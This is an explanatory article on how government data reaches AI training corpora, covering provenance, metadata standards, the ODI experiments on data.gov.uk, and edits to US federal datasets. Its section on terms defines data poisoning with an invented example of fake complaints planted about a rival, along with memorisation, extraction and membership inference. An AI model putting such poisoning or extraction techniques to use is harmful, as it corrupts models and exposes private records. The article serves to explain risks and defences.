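# Public sector data release and the safety of models trained on it

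## How public records become training data

Public sector data release occurs when a government body, public university, library or publicly funded research project publishes data for everyone or shares it with approved users. The data includes census tables, court judgments, bus timetables, research papers and hospital records. Much of it reaches AI models. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from a training corpus (the text, tables or images that a developer feeds to a model). Developers build that corpus largely from copies of the public web, where governments publish a great deal. Mistakes and deliberate tampering in public records can therefore affect a model's answers, which can also reveal private details about the people in the records.

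Public bodies mostly collect records in the course of other work. *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) lists the registration of births and businesses, healthcare, schooling, policing and censuses among the sources of these records. An entry a clerk made to get a boiler repaired may years later become a few dozen of the trillions of tokens in a training corpus.

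### Three forms of release

In open publication, a public body decides to put a dataset online for anyone to reuse. It usually does so on an open data portal, a website where a government lists and publishes datasets, such as Data.gov in the United States or Britain's data.gov.uk, now called *National Data Library*. Officials choose what goes into the file, prepare it and attach a licence.

Public bodies have much less choice about what they publish under transparency law. Freedom-of-information acts, court rules and regulators' disclosure duties oblige them to release documents written for other purposes, such as emails, letters and case files. Staff black out what the law protects, often against a deadline, and any protected material they miss is released too. The people who wrote or appear in these documents seldom expected strangers to read them.

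Controlled access means releasing records only to approved users under a contract. It often happens inside a secure data environment, a computing platform where approved researchers can analyse sensitive records but may not take them away. Staff normally remove names and other direct identifiers first, but people may still be recognisable from the de-identified data. A contract without such a platform is a weak control. Adams and colleagues describe how Britain's National Health Service agreed in late 2015 to share records with the AI company DeepMind, which was building an app to speed up the diagnosis of acute kidney injury. The health service handed over 1.6 million patients' personal health information, and the two parties did not follow the safeguards in force. Public protest and sanctions came only after the project became known.

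Adams and colleagues sort data sharing by legal arrangement: open data, contracts, stewardship by a trusted body, and public-private partnerships. For model training, who can get a copy matters more, because a web crawler can collect anything that is publicly available but nothing behind a login.

### From portal to model

In an invented example, a council exports a 1.2 MiB spreadsheet of housing complaints from the system its housing officers use. Each of the 4,200 rows covers one complaint, with a reference number, a date, a ward code, a category (damp, heating, lifts), the number of days until the repair, and free text in which an officer typed what the tenant said. One entry mentions black mould in a child's bedroom and gives the flat number.

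The council publishes the dataset on a portal page with metadata, which is structured information about who made the dataset, when, how, under what licence and with what known faults. One known fault is that until April 2023 the council counted every repeat complaint as a new one, so the sharp fall in that year's figures comes from a change in counting. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) recommend publishing this kind of metadata, including ownership, licence, update schedule and quality status. They also cite a warning from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, that raw data without information on quality or provenance invites misuse.

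Some information about the records' origin is still lost. In the housing system, each complaint had links to inspection reports and repair orders, but the export dropped them. The National Archives similarly told the guidelines' drafters that a record gets much of its context from its relationship to other records, which is why archivists try to keep records in the order their creators gave them. The council also overwrites the file every quarter. Many public datasets lack version control because their publishers were thinking of transparency rather than machine use.

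A web crawl is an automated copy of a large part of the web, and developers most often train on the one made by Common Crawl, an American nonprofit. Its executive director, Skrenta (2025), writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that the crawler collects publicly accessible pages and obeys the standard file that site owners can use to refuse crawlers. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research body, counted 13,556 pages of data.gov.uk in Common Crawl as of April 2024. The crawler kept only the first 1 MiB of each file before March 2025, and has kept the first 5 MiB since then. The older limit would have cut about 700 rows from the end of the council's spreadsheet. If the council sorts by date, those rows are the newest complaints, and the remaining rows would not show that any are missing.

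A crawl records the web address and time of each capture, but it tends to lose the connection between a data file and the page that describes it. Portals express that connection in DCAT, a standard vocabulary for describing datasets, but the ODI found that crawling infrastructure does not fully support it. People can also republish a spreadsheet themselves. For example, a volunteer downloads it, tidies the columns and uploads it to a dataset-hosting site under a new title, with a description that omits the note about repeat complaints, and the volunteer then appears to be the source.

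A developer who wants to train on a crawl has to filter it first. Programs extract the plain text, then discard spam, unwanted languages and anything that does not look like decent prose. There is too much text for people to do this by reading. FineWeb, one well-known filtered corpus, holds up to 15 trillion tokens, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). In the complaints file, a filter that favours sentences over strings of figures would perversely discard the dates and ward codes and keep the free text, which includes the mould and the flat number. A deduplication program then looks for identical or nearly identical documents and keeps one of each. If a local news site has reprinted the list, the program may keep the reprint and discard the original, which removes the council's name altogether. The British guidelines include a self-assessment question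 on whether "rights, redaction, and sensitivity travel with extracted content", and in this example none of them does.

The developer then splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits, each with its own number, and packs them into sequences of fixed length. The developer usually leaves out web addresses and licence fields at this point, if they have not already been removed. Tables also lose context because the column headings appear only at the top of the spreadsheet, so a sequence that begins at row 2,000 contains a "41" with no indication that it means days until repair. The whole file comes to perhaps 300,000 tokens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the typical corpus at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, so even at the low end the council's share is about one and a half millionths.

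Training removes whatever information about the data's source is left. The training program presents a sequence, compares the model's prediction for each next token with the actual token, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual token more probable. Every other sequence in the corpus adjusts the same parameters, so none of them represents the council's data alone. As Hohensinner and colleagues put it, parameters do not link back to the training data by default. A user who later asks about damp in that council's flats might get the right figure, a wrong one, or a confident claim that conditions improved greatly in 2023, and the parameters alone will not show where the answer came from. An AI system that consults the portal when the question is asked avoids this problem. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Traceable AI Answers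 for Public Data* describes a prototype that works this way and gives answers that users can trace to their source.

### Terms for what can go wrong

A dataset's provenance is the record of where it came from, how it was changed and the terms under which someone obtained it. For the complaints file, this record would show that the housing department exported the data in April under an open licence and that a volunteer later renamed the columns.

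Data poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering training data to change how a model behaves. A repair firm could poison the complaints file by submitting hundreds of fake complaints about a rival, worded so that a model would associate the rival's name with mould. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term more broadly, for any adversarial attack during the training stage. It distinguishes attacks that degrade a model's performance overall from those that change its behaviour only on a few chosen inputs. The latter are harder to notice because they usually don't affect ordinary performance figures. NIST also notes that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

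Contamination by false content happens when erroneous or fabricated material enters a training corpus without anyone intending to attack a model. Much bad data gets in this way. For example, an officer may type 410 days instead of 41, and the error is copied with the file. Test contamination, a separate problem, is the presence of test questions or test data in the training corpus, which makes a model look more able than it is. Suppose a researcher tests how well a model can analyse a spreadsheet by asking which ward had the most damp complaints. If the corpus already contained a news story with the answer, a correct reply is not evidence that the model analysed the spreadsheet.

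Memorisation means that a model stores specific training examples, as opposed to general patterns. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) loosely describes it as the model assigning unusually high probability to a particular training sequence. A model has memorised the mould complaint if it gives the officer's exact wording a far higher probability than an equally plausible complaint that nobody made. Extraction means getting the model to output what it has memorised. For example, someone types the first half of the entry and the model supplies the rest, including the flat number.

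Extraction is the narrower of these two ideas, and the difference between them often causes confusion. A model can hold a sequence that no known prompt will produce, so a failed extraction attempt does not show that the complaint is absent from the model. A successful attempt can also mislead, because models sometimes complete short, predictable phrases that were not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues therefore insist on a comparison with similar text from outside the training data.

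Membership inference is working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. A landlord who has a copy of a tenant's complaint might compare the model's response to it with its response to similar, unpublished complaints, and conclude that the tenant's was in the training data. This reveals little if the file was openly published, but finding that someone's record was in a de-identified file of psychiatric patients reveals that they were a psychiatric patient.

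In a corpus audit, people outside the developer examine a training corpus directly instead of guessing what it contains. A tenants' association could search a published corpus for the name of its tower block and find three slightly different copies of the complaints. However, most corpora are closed to such audits. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sorts models into proprietary ones, whose makers decide what to reveal about the data; open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run but whose data may stay private; and a few that are released in full, including the data.

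### Why withdrawal does not work

If a tenant recognises her flat in the file and the council deletes it the same afternoon, everyone who copied it still has it, and the council has no list of who they are. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) explains that anyone can copy data perfectly at almost no cost, so tracking every copy becomes nearly impossible once the data is out. The same ease of copying can protect useful data, such as climate records, from deletion. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Harvard's Library Innovation Lab copied 311,000 datasets from Data.gov, and its *Public Data Project* aims to keep such data available whatever the publisher does.

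Common Crawl shows how limited a removal can be even when the holder of the copy agrees to it. According to Skrenta, the foundation cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. On request, it leaves the material out of later crawls and hides it from its public search tools. PPC Land's *common crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that storage logs show no change to any content file since 2016. In November 2025, The Atlantic accused the foundation of misleading publishers, because articles were still available after their owners had asked for removal. Skrenta denied the accusation, according to Search Engine Land. The two sides largely agree on what is in the archive but disagree on whether hiding a page from an index counts as removing it. Hiding a page does not remove it for developers who download the archive files directly. By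 June 2026, American publishers were demanding that Common Crawl delete the archive itself, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*.

An objection also does not automatically reach the people who use the data. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing the legal opt-out requests it receives because many users of its data did not know about them. In a submission to a British consultation on copyright, Common Crawl argued that whoever trains on the data should apply these opt-outs, rather than the organisation that crawls it. This argument has some merit, because some people use an archive without ever training a model. But it leaves the council relying on developers it has never heard of to check for opt-outs and apply them.

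A trained model is even harder to correct. Researchers can edit individual facts in a model's parameters, but Hohensinner and colleagues find no general solution for erasing a person's data. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the file or any near-copy, including the news site's reprint. This is very expensive and doesn't change earlier versions that people have already downloaded. The council could at least learn something about where its data went by using canary tokens, which Hausenloy and colleagues propose. These are unique strings that a publisher plants in a dataset. If a model later reproduces one, its developer very probably used the data, though a model's failure to reproduce it proves little. Canaries also can't bring the data back, so the officer who reads through the free-text column before publication has more power over the outcome than anyone who acts later.

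### Why governments release data for AI anyway

The most direct argument is that people already ask chatbots about benefits, taxes and school places, and those answers should come from the responsible office. The Open Source Initiative's *Governments as data providers for AI* offers some experimental support. It reports a test in which researchers removed the influence of government websites from language models and then questioned them. The models fabricated more answers, and answers to niche questions depended most on the government pages. This evidence covers web pages written in prose and does not extend to spreadsheets, which the same project found models could barely recall.

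Public data also offers an alternative to indiscriminate scraping. The Pile, a widely used open corpus, drew criticism for including Books3, a collection of pirated books, and later went offline. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, its successor, the Common Pile, consists of 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. Government documents suit such a corpus well because American law excludes works of the federal government from copyright. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) cites this exclusion among the legal grounds for its own collection. Elsewhere, a public body can often achieve much the same with a licence.

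Lawful reuse also matters for safety because a developer who may redistribute the training data can publish the whole corpus, and outsiders can then search it for errors, private details and signs of tampering. They can also compare the copies of public records with the official originals, which often still exist. Developers can rarely lawfully publish a corpus of scraped novels and news articles, since that would mean publishing the works themselves.

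Some advocates also hope open data will loosen the hold of a few American companies. In an interview for *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), Pierre-Carl Langlais, co-founder of the French company Pleias, argues that small models trained on fully open data could serve public administrations that do not want to rely on a foreign supplier. According to the same passage, however, the largest companies may gain most from open datasets because they have the computing power to exploit them. Pleias hopes to address this by making small models competitive, but its success would depend more on the market than on the data being open.

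None of these benefits requires a council to publish the number of a flat with mould in it. Whether a given release is a good idea depends on its contents and on what developers do with them, and for any release, from a portal to a hospital database, that comes down to four questions:

1. Origin: can anyone trace what a model absorbed back to the body that published it, and to the right version?
2. Corruption: how easily could false material get into the data, by accident or by design, and who would notice?
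3. Sensitive records: does a model trained on the data repeat or otherwise give away facts about real people?
4. Checking: can anyone outside the developer examine what went into the model?

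## What models take from data.gov.uk, and how portals document their data

Developers seldom disclose what is in a training corpus, so a government that wants to know whether models have learned from its data must infer it from how they behave. In December 2024, two ODI researchers tried this with one experiment on government web pages about welfare benefits and another on statistics from data.gov.uk (Majithia and Simperl, 2024, *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*). They concluded that the web pages matter a good deal to language models and that the portal does not. Their conclusion about the web pages is probably right, though its headline figure is shaky. Their conclusion about the portal may be right too, but the experiment could not have established it.

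### Making models forget welfare pages

A direct test would be to train a model twice, with and without the government pages, and compare the results. That costs too much and requires the full corpus, so Majithia and Simperl used machine unlearning, which works like training in reverse. Other researchers had developed the method to remove harmful or copyrighted text from a trained model.

Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token that the model rated 50% likely adds about 0.7, and one that it rated 1% likely adds about 4.6. Unlearning raises the loss on a target text while holding it steady on a "safe" text. If L is the loss and θ stands for the parameters, each step from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ should meet two conditions:

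- L(θₜ₊₁, target) > L(θₜ, target)
- L(θₜ₊₁, safe) ≈ L(θₜ, safe)

The second condition is needed because the easiest way to raise the loss on any text is to ruin the model. To enforce it, the procedure penalises changes that move the model's predictions on the safe text away from the original model's. It calculates the difference as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The researchers ran the procedure for 1,000 steps.

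The target text came from 20 government web pages. Eleven covered Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, four covered Child Benefit, and three covered an allowance for disabled children. The other two covered Carer's Allowance and mental health support for the armed forces. Common Crawl had captured all of them before April 2024, so the models could have been trained on them. The safe text was passages from one Wikipedia article on English constitutional law.

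The researchers applied this unlearning method to five versions of three small open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and Google's Gemma with 2 billion. Before and after unlearning, they asked each version 18 questions that a citizen might have about benefits, plus a control question about welfare in the United States. Majithia graded all 190 answers by hand against the text of the government pages. He counted language errors separately from knowledge errors, such as a wrong amount, a missing condition or an invented detail.

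After unlearning, the models stayed fluent, but their knowledge errors rose by 42.6% on average. In one case, a single parent with a new part-time job asked about claiming Child Benefit, and a Llama model wrongly answered that certain income-related benefits would affect the payment.

Answers about mental health support for veterans hardly changed, while answers about claiming Child Benefit abroad, or about students' eligibility for Universal Credit, got much worse. Majithia and Simperl suspected that models can draw on newspapers, charities and forums for widely discussed topics. To check, they searched Google for each question and counted how many of the first ten non-government results could answer it. The model's answers worsened less on questions that more of these results could answer.

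The paper does not consider a simpler explanation. Fifteen of the 20 target pages were about Universal Credit or Child Benefit, and only one was about mental health in the forces, so the procedure had much more text with which to damage the first two topics. This can't fully explain the results, since the damage was only moderate for some Universal Credit questions, such as how often payments arrive. But with 18 questions, it is hard to separate the two effects.

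A model that has unlearned the pages also probably differs from one that never saw them. Raising the loss on a government sentence about Child Benefit probably also makes the model worse at the same fact in a charity's wording, in which case the experiment overstates what the government pages contributed. The control question about American welfare was too remote to reveal this. A question about the British state pension would have been more informative. One person did all the grading, on a subject whose rules are easy to get wrong. The paper's worked example accepts the statement that Child Benefit counts as household income in a Universal Credit calculation, although the rules disregard it. These problems don't make it likely that the pages are unimportant, but the 42.6% should not be taken as a measurement of their importance.

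### Asking models for official figures

Unlearning suits prose, and the portal's datasets are mostly tables, so for the second experiment Majithia and Simperl simply asked the models for numbers. They picked five datasets from a random sample of the portal's spreadsheet files:

- the share of English households with a working smoke alarm
- police stop-and-search rates for Black people
- injuries to railway workers
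- deaths in London attributable to air pollution
- an index of the prices that farmers pay for supplies

They added the Bank of England's interest rate and the UK population as controls. Both come from outside the portal and get wide press coverage.

A base model, which lacks the further training that makes a chatbot, continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave each base model an unfinished line, such as the name of a statistic and a year followed by "was", and looked at the number it supplied. They used four wordings, one of them laid out like rows of a spreadsheet, and tried each on its own, after one earlier year's figure, and after five earlier years' figures. They asked the chat version of each model one plain question. That made 13 tests per dataset for each model, or 195 across three models and five datasets. Five of these tests succeeded.

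Majithia and Simperl inferred that data.gov.uk was not part of the models' training corpora, but their control tests undermine this. Only Llama gave correct figures for the interest rate and the population. Gemma and Qwen failed even though news sites print these figures constantly and both models had almost certainly seen them in training. Their failures on obscure farm prices are therefore not evidence for or against training on data.gov.uk, and these two models account for 130 of the 195 tests. Majithia and Simperl concede that the poor control results make the study less robust, but keep their conclusion.

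The 65 tests on Llama are better evidence, but still weak. A model of this size would probably fail to memorise a figure that appeared in its corpus only once or twice among trillions of tokens. The chat versions sometimes declined to answer, which doesn't show that they hadn't memorised the figure. And a model given five years of smoke alarm figures can often guess the sixth by continuing the trend.

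In its press summary, the ODI went further and described government datasets as "currently unknown to AI models". It blamed their format, and contrasted the five successes with the thousands of portal pages in Common Crawl. But data.gov.uk mostly contains links. *The National Data Library* (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026) explains that public bodies publish the data on their own sites and the portal points to it. A crawled portal page would typically hold a dataset's title and description, with the numbers in a file on another server. The number of portal pages in the crawl therefore indicates very little about whether the crawl also included the statistics.

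The result also should not be assumed to apply to current systems. The models tested were small even by 2024 standards, and Majithia and Simperl would ideally have tested the leading commercial models of the time. Larger models have memorised some famous census tables and official statistics.

It isn't clear that governments should want models to memorise their statistics. The US Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025) advises against answering statistical questions from training data, because language models produce text by probability and the figures keep changing. The department, which includes the Census Bureau, prefers AI systems to fetch the number from the official source and cite it. By this standard, a model that has memorised no statistics but looks up the current file does better than one that confidently repeats the 2021 figure. The lookup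 works only if the file is still available and its documentation explains what the numbers mean.

### What lies behind the link

Lanman and Panayotova, who work on data.gov.uk, reported in November 2026 that over 30% of the portal's links to files had been broken. Their team has cut this to about 7% by removing 60,818 dead links and repairing others. The links broke because some councils and health service trusts merged or closed and took their websites down, commercial hosting companies went out of business, and some publishers moved their data without updating the address.

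Until recently the portal kept entries for datasets that no longer existed, as a historical record. The team now relies on the National Archives, which keeps copies of government websites. The change makes sense for most users, who found dead links the portal's biggest fault, but it is a small loss for anyone tracing a model's wrong answer to an old spreadsheet, because the dead entry at least showed that the spreadsheet had existed. Lanman and Panayotova acknowledge that publishers did not always archive files before removing them.

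Datasets with working links can still be poorly documented. The US Commerce Department has more than 150,000 open datasets and admits that their metadata and documentation are inconsistent across its bureaus. The AI company Faculty told the drafters of the UK government's guidelines that metadata was often minimal or missing for the tabular datasets it handled for the Department for Education. Both accounts are impressions from people who work with the data and are not backed by counts.

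### One record, filled in

Two formats dominate the advice on how to document a dataset. DCAT, the catalogue vocabulary that portals already use, comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that sets web standards. It describes a dataset as a whole. The American government has its own version, DCAT-US, and the Commerce Department lists the fields in it that matter most for AI, along with some extra ones. For the invented council's file of housing complaints, a record with these fields might look like this:

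| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent reference number for this release |
| Publisher | The council's housing department |
| Temporal coverage | April 2021 to March 2026 |
| Modification date | 14 April 2026 |
| Version | 21 (replaces 20) |
| Version notes | Adds January to March 2026; corrects one repair time from 410 days to 41 |
| Provenance | Export from the housing officers' system, without links to inspection reports or repair orders |
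| Licence | Open Government Licence |
| Rights | The council allows model training; the licence excludes personal data |
| Access restriction | None |
| Data dictionary | Link to a list of the six columns and their meanings |
| Documentation | Link to a note that every repeat complaint counted as new until April 2023 |

If the publisher doesn't know a value, the department advises keeping the field and entering "unknown" so that readers can see the gap. Filling in the record can also reveal that the council has included data in the file that it never licensed anyone to use. Here, the rights entry excludes personal data from the licence, but the free-text column contains a tenant's flat number.

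DCAT describes the dataset as a whole and can only point to a separate data dictionary for the meaning of each column. Croissant, a format that the engineering consortium MLCommons released in early 2024, also describes what is inside the file. A Croissant record for the complaints would name the spreadsheet and list each column with its type and meaning. It would describe the repair column, for example, as a whole number of days from complaint to repair. Machine-learning software can read this description and load the file correctly in a few lines of code, so the "41" in row 2,000 would load with its column name attached.

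By January 2025, about 400,000 datasets had Croissant records on Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three sites where developers commonly look for training data. The format extends schema.org, a vocabulary that about 50 million websites use to label their content for search engines and other software. Croissant does not match DCAT-US exactly, so a public body that wants to use both has to maintain two descriptions of each dataset. The Commerce Department suggests that its bureaus consider Croissant, or a similar format, for data that developers train on. The British guidelines recommend DCAT and Dublin Core, an older library standard, and omit Croissant.

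Both formats mainly help a developer who is looking for a particular dataset. They help much less when a developer trains on a web crawl, because crawling tends to separate the record from the file. The provenance field is also typed in by a person, and neither format prevents errors in it.

A dataset can have a record in the right format and still be poorly documented. In *An actionable framework for AI-ready data*, Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues (2026) set out 13 criteria covering the data, its metadata and the infrastructure around it, and applied them to three datasets. They judged one of these, Re-LAION-2B, not ready for AI. It is a collection of image links and captions that the nonprofit LAION drew from Common Crawl. Hugging Face had automatically generated a basic Croissant record for it, but the dataset had no descriptive page, and LAION had not dealt with the faces and licence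 plates in the pictures.

The researchers passed the other two datasets, both scientific. ERA5, a record of the world's weather since 1940 from a European forecasting centre, met every criterion that applied to it. When its producers found errors in stratospheric temperatures, they issued a corrected version under a new number and let users choose between the versions. The Protein Data Bank, which archives the structures of proteins, passed based on its entry for human insulin. That entry fully met only seven criteria, one fewer than Re-LAION-2B, which did not pass. The overall verdict therefore rests on the researchers' judgement of which failures matter, and another assessor might well disagree. Three hand-picked datasets also can't show what is typical of a government portal, where few files have had decades of attention from specialists.

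### What the official guidance covers

The ODI's criteria are the basis of the British guidelines, which the government published on 19 January 2026. These group their advice under four "pillars": technical optimisation; data and metadata quality; organisation and infrastructure; and legal, security and ethical compliance. The drafters interviewed seven public bodies and expert organisations. They also wrote a self-assessment checklist for teams that are building AI systems with government data. The American guidance, from January 2025, rests on 37 responses to a public consultation and a series of workshops, and is addressed to officials who publish data. Several items in the two documents bear on the safety of models:

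| Concern | UK checklist | US Commerce guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The team knows the data's source and how its producer made it, can trace extracted pieces back to source files, and can rebuild the training set exactly | Permanent identifiers, provenance and version fields, published processing code |
| Permission to train | The team knows whether it may train, fine-tune or evaluate on the data, and which uses are off limits | A machine-readable label on all data available for training; licence and rights fields |
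| Sensitive fields | Clear flags on personal and confidential fields | An access-restriction field; raw data only where confidentiality allows |
| Tampering | Automatic detection of breaks and anomalies | Digital signatures, as future work |
| Memorisation | No item | No item |

The most demanding British item is reconstructing the training set exactly. A team that can do this can search the set for a false record after a model gives a bad answer. But if the publisher overwrites its file every quarter, as the council does, the team must have kept its own copy.

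The checklist's larger weakness is that a team inside government fills it in about its own project, responding to statements such as "I know what happens if an AI use case changes". A foreign company that collects the same file in a crawl never sees the checklist. The American approach of attaching permissions to the data reaches more people because any developer can read a label, though developers may not obey it.

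Neither document mentions data poisoning or memorisation by name. The Commerce Department comes closest to discussing poisoning when it warns that falsified data can introduce biases or vulnerabilities into models, and proposes digital signatures as a defence. A digital signature is a cryptographic code that lets anyone confirm that a file came from its stated publisher and hasn't been altered since. Signatures would expose altered copies on dataset-hosting sites. They would also have helped later in 2025, when US agencies changed or removed federal datasets and people with older copies needed to show that those copies were genuine. But signatures can't detect data that was already false when it was published. If a repair firm submits fake complaints about a rival, the council will sign them along with the real ones.

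The British guidance does recommend some measures that would help with memorisation, though it presents them as general privacy protection. These include replacing personal details with invented ones and using differential privacy, which adds calculated random noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the result. Departments should also assess the risk of re-identification before they share personal data.

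Other parts of the same guidelines conflict with their privacy advice. They recommend raw or lightly cleaned records for training and describe aggregated tables as "generally unsuitable", because adding records up removes the variation that a model learns from. The Commerce Department likewise wants bureaus to publish raw data alongside summaries where confidentiality permits, on websites that crawlers can easily copy. This is plainly good advice for rainfall readings, but for housing complaints it favours one row per tenant, with an officer's notes, over a table of totals by ward. A model can memorise a tenant's flat number from those rows but not from the totals. Officials who follow the guidance on usefulness and treat the privacy advice as a separate legal formality could easily increase the privacy risk.

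### The National Data Library

The National Data Library is Britain's main attempt to improve this. In January 2026 a progress update, *National Data Library*, announced five projects to test better data sharing, on subjects such as energy bills, adult social care, and climate and weather data. Wray reported the launch in June 2026 in *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*. The government planned to turn data.gov.uk into "a single trusted gateway" to curated, high-quality public data.

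So far the library mostly makes public data easier to find. Its *National Data Library* home page offers curated collections on topics such as transport, land and the environment, a searchable directory, and a manual for officials who manage data. The files stay with the bodies that publish them, so whether an old version survives still depends on the council.

Responsibility for the library has also moved. In September 2025, the science and technology department set up a group of outside experts to advise on the library's design, but not to make decisions. The group finished its work a year later, according to the UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026). The library is now part of the Government Chief Data Officer's wider work, within the Department for Culture, Media and Sport.

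Digital Watch's *UK project tests how legal data can support AI use in government* describes a joint study by the Government Digital Service and the National Archives of whether legislation and case law are fit for AI. In the first phase, which ended in April 2026, they found the Archives' legal data close to ready, and credited its quality, the staff's skills and long-established governance. Legal publishing depends on knowing which wording of an act was in force on a given day. The Archives had told the drafters of the January guidelines that good legal data needs detailed versions and links between records, both of which a quarterly spreadsheet of complaints lacks. The next phase will look at the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside databases, which could let a chatbot fetch the current text of an act instead of reproducing an old version from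 its training data.

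## US federal datasets changed or removed in 2025

US federal agencies deliberately took down or edited many datasets in the months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, whereas the dead links on data.gov.uk came mostly from mergers, closures and neglect. Most of the US data removed in the first weeks came back. The edits matter more to model developers, because agencies seldom recorded them and a developer who has only the new file can't tell that an older one existed.

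### Removals and restorations

Agencies removed about 8,000 pages from federal websites within a few days of 31 January 2025, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. *Where's the data??* (Hjerpe, 2026) describes how they also took down datasets and tools for using them along with the pages. The agencies did this to comply with executive orders on diversity programmes and gender. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) removed 203 databases between 21 January and 11 February, according to a count cited in The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*.

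Public outcry and court orders reversed much of this, though some datasets came back altered or are no longer updated. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?*, from August 2026, gives several cases. The CDC restored its Social Vulnerability Index under a court order but no longer updates it. The Household Pulse Survey lost its gender identity fields. By May 2026 they were back in the historical data, but the survey no longer includes the question. Historical files downloaded in 2025 could therefore lack the fields, while copies downloaded in 2024 and 2026 have them.

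News reports have often put the loss at 3,000 datasets. That figure generally comes from the counter on Data.gov, which fell by roughly that much in the administration's first weeks. But the counter had just risen by 6,000, from 301,000 on 19 November to 307,000 on 19 January, according to the Library Innovation Lab's *Preserving Public U.S. Federal Data* (2025). Data.gov mostly holds links, which it updates from agencies' own lists about once a day. In the Library Innovation Lab's *Libraries and Public Access to Federal Data* (2026), Christopher Marcum, a former senior statistician at the White House budget office, explains one cause of the swings. When an agency grouped five datasets into a collection, the count fell by four even though nobody had removed anything.

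Marcum estimates from his audit that 3,000 to 4,000 datasets became unavailable to the public, according to the Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions*, which adds that volunteers had copied some of them. In many other cases, agencies removed a tool for interpreting data but left the data online. Counting only datasets that the government has stopped producing gives a much smaller number. dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* listed 38 of these on 5 October 2026, among 375 entries that also cover deleted variables and tools.

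Agencies gave reasons for ending some of these datasets. The Agriculture Department called its food security survey "redundant" and said its annual count of mink pelts was no longer necessary. The Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped publishing economic output for metropolitan areas, partly because publishing those totals meant suppressing more county figures for privacy. The Federation of American Scientists accepts the bureau's privacy reason and leaves the case out of its count, since statistical agencies retire series under every president. The Department of Homeland Security gave no explanation when its monthly tables of immigration arrests and deportations stopped after 16 January 2025.

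### Edits to health datasets

Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, looked for changes in datasets that had stayed online. They used lists that federal law requires agencies to keep, which give each dataset's identifier, title, description and dates. The lists came from the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and covered 20 January to 25 March 2025. For each dataset, they found an older copy in the Internet Archive and compared the wording of the two versions, but not the numbers, by hand with Microsoft Word's comparison tool.

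Of 232 datasets, 114 (49%) had substantial alterations, according to results quoted in *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (Mather, 2025). In 106 of those, "sex" replaced "gender". The changes affected column headers or other categories in 89 datasets, and only descriptive text in the remaining 25. Only 15 of the 114 had a log entry or any other sign of the change. A few edits concerned other subjects, such as the replacement of "social determinants of health" with "non medical factors" in four datasets. Only 4% of the changes dated from late January, when the takedowns were in the news, and 72% came in March.

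*Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025) opens with a Veterans Affairs dataset on health care use in 2021. The department published the dataset in 2022 and left it unchanged until 5 March 2025, when it renamed the "gender" column "sex" and made the same substitution in the title and description. The dataset's change log was still empty on 1 May. The agencies making such edits had neither confirmed nor explained them. Freilich and Kesselheim suggest that staff were following a presidential directive to remove "messages that promote or otherwise inculcate gender ideology", which fits the timing and wording of the edits.

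Euronews (2025) describes the 232 datasets as ones that agencies had edited during those two months, so the 49% would be a poor estimate for federal health data as a whole. Many datasets also could not be compared because they had no archived copy. Nobody checked the numbers in the datasets, so the study doesn't show whether agencies altered them.

The harm from a changed label depends on what the agency originally asked. Sex usually refers to biological characteristics and gender to social roles and identity, so if people answered a question about gender, a column headed "sex" misdescribes their answers. But in a quarter of the altered datasets, the edit made the documentation more consistent, because it had used both words for the same data. Some of the edits may well have been corrections, but 99 of the 114 altered datasets had no change log entry to show which.

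Agencies also changed what they collect. Marketplace's *Federal data has been disappearing under Trump* (2025) reported that by July 2025, Denice Ross of the Federation of American Scientists and her colleagues had identified over 400 changes to federal forms and surveys that followed the administration's priorities. The National Crime Victimization Survey, for instance, lost its answer options on sexual orientation and gender identity. These changes are easier to trace than a renamed column, because the law requires public notice before an agency substantively changes a survey. Even so, a model trained on the whole series is trained on answers to two different sets of questions under the same survey name.

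### Two versions of one table

In this invented example, an agency publishes a small table of clinic visits in 2022 and edits it in March 2025, keeping the same web address and identifier. The hashes below are also invented, and they are shortened.

| | Copy A, from December 2024 | Copy B, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Header | gender,visits | sex,visits |
| First row | F,1204 | F,1204 |
| Second row | M,9310 | M,9310 |
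| SHA-256 hash | 7c1e…04ab | e95d…b362 |

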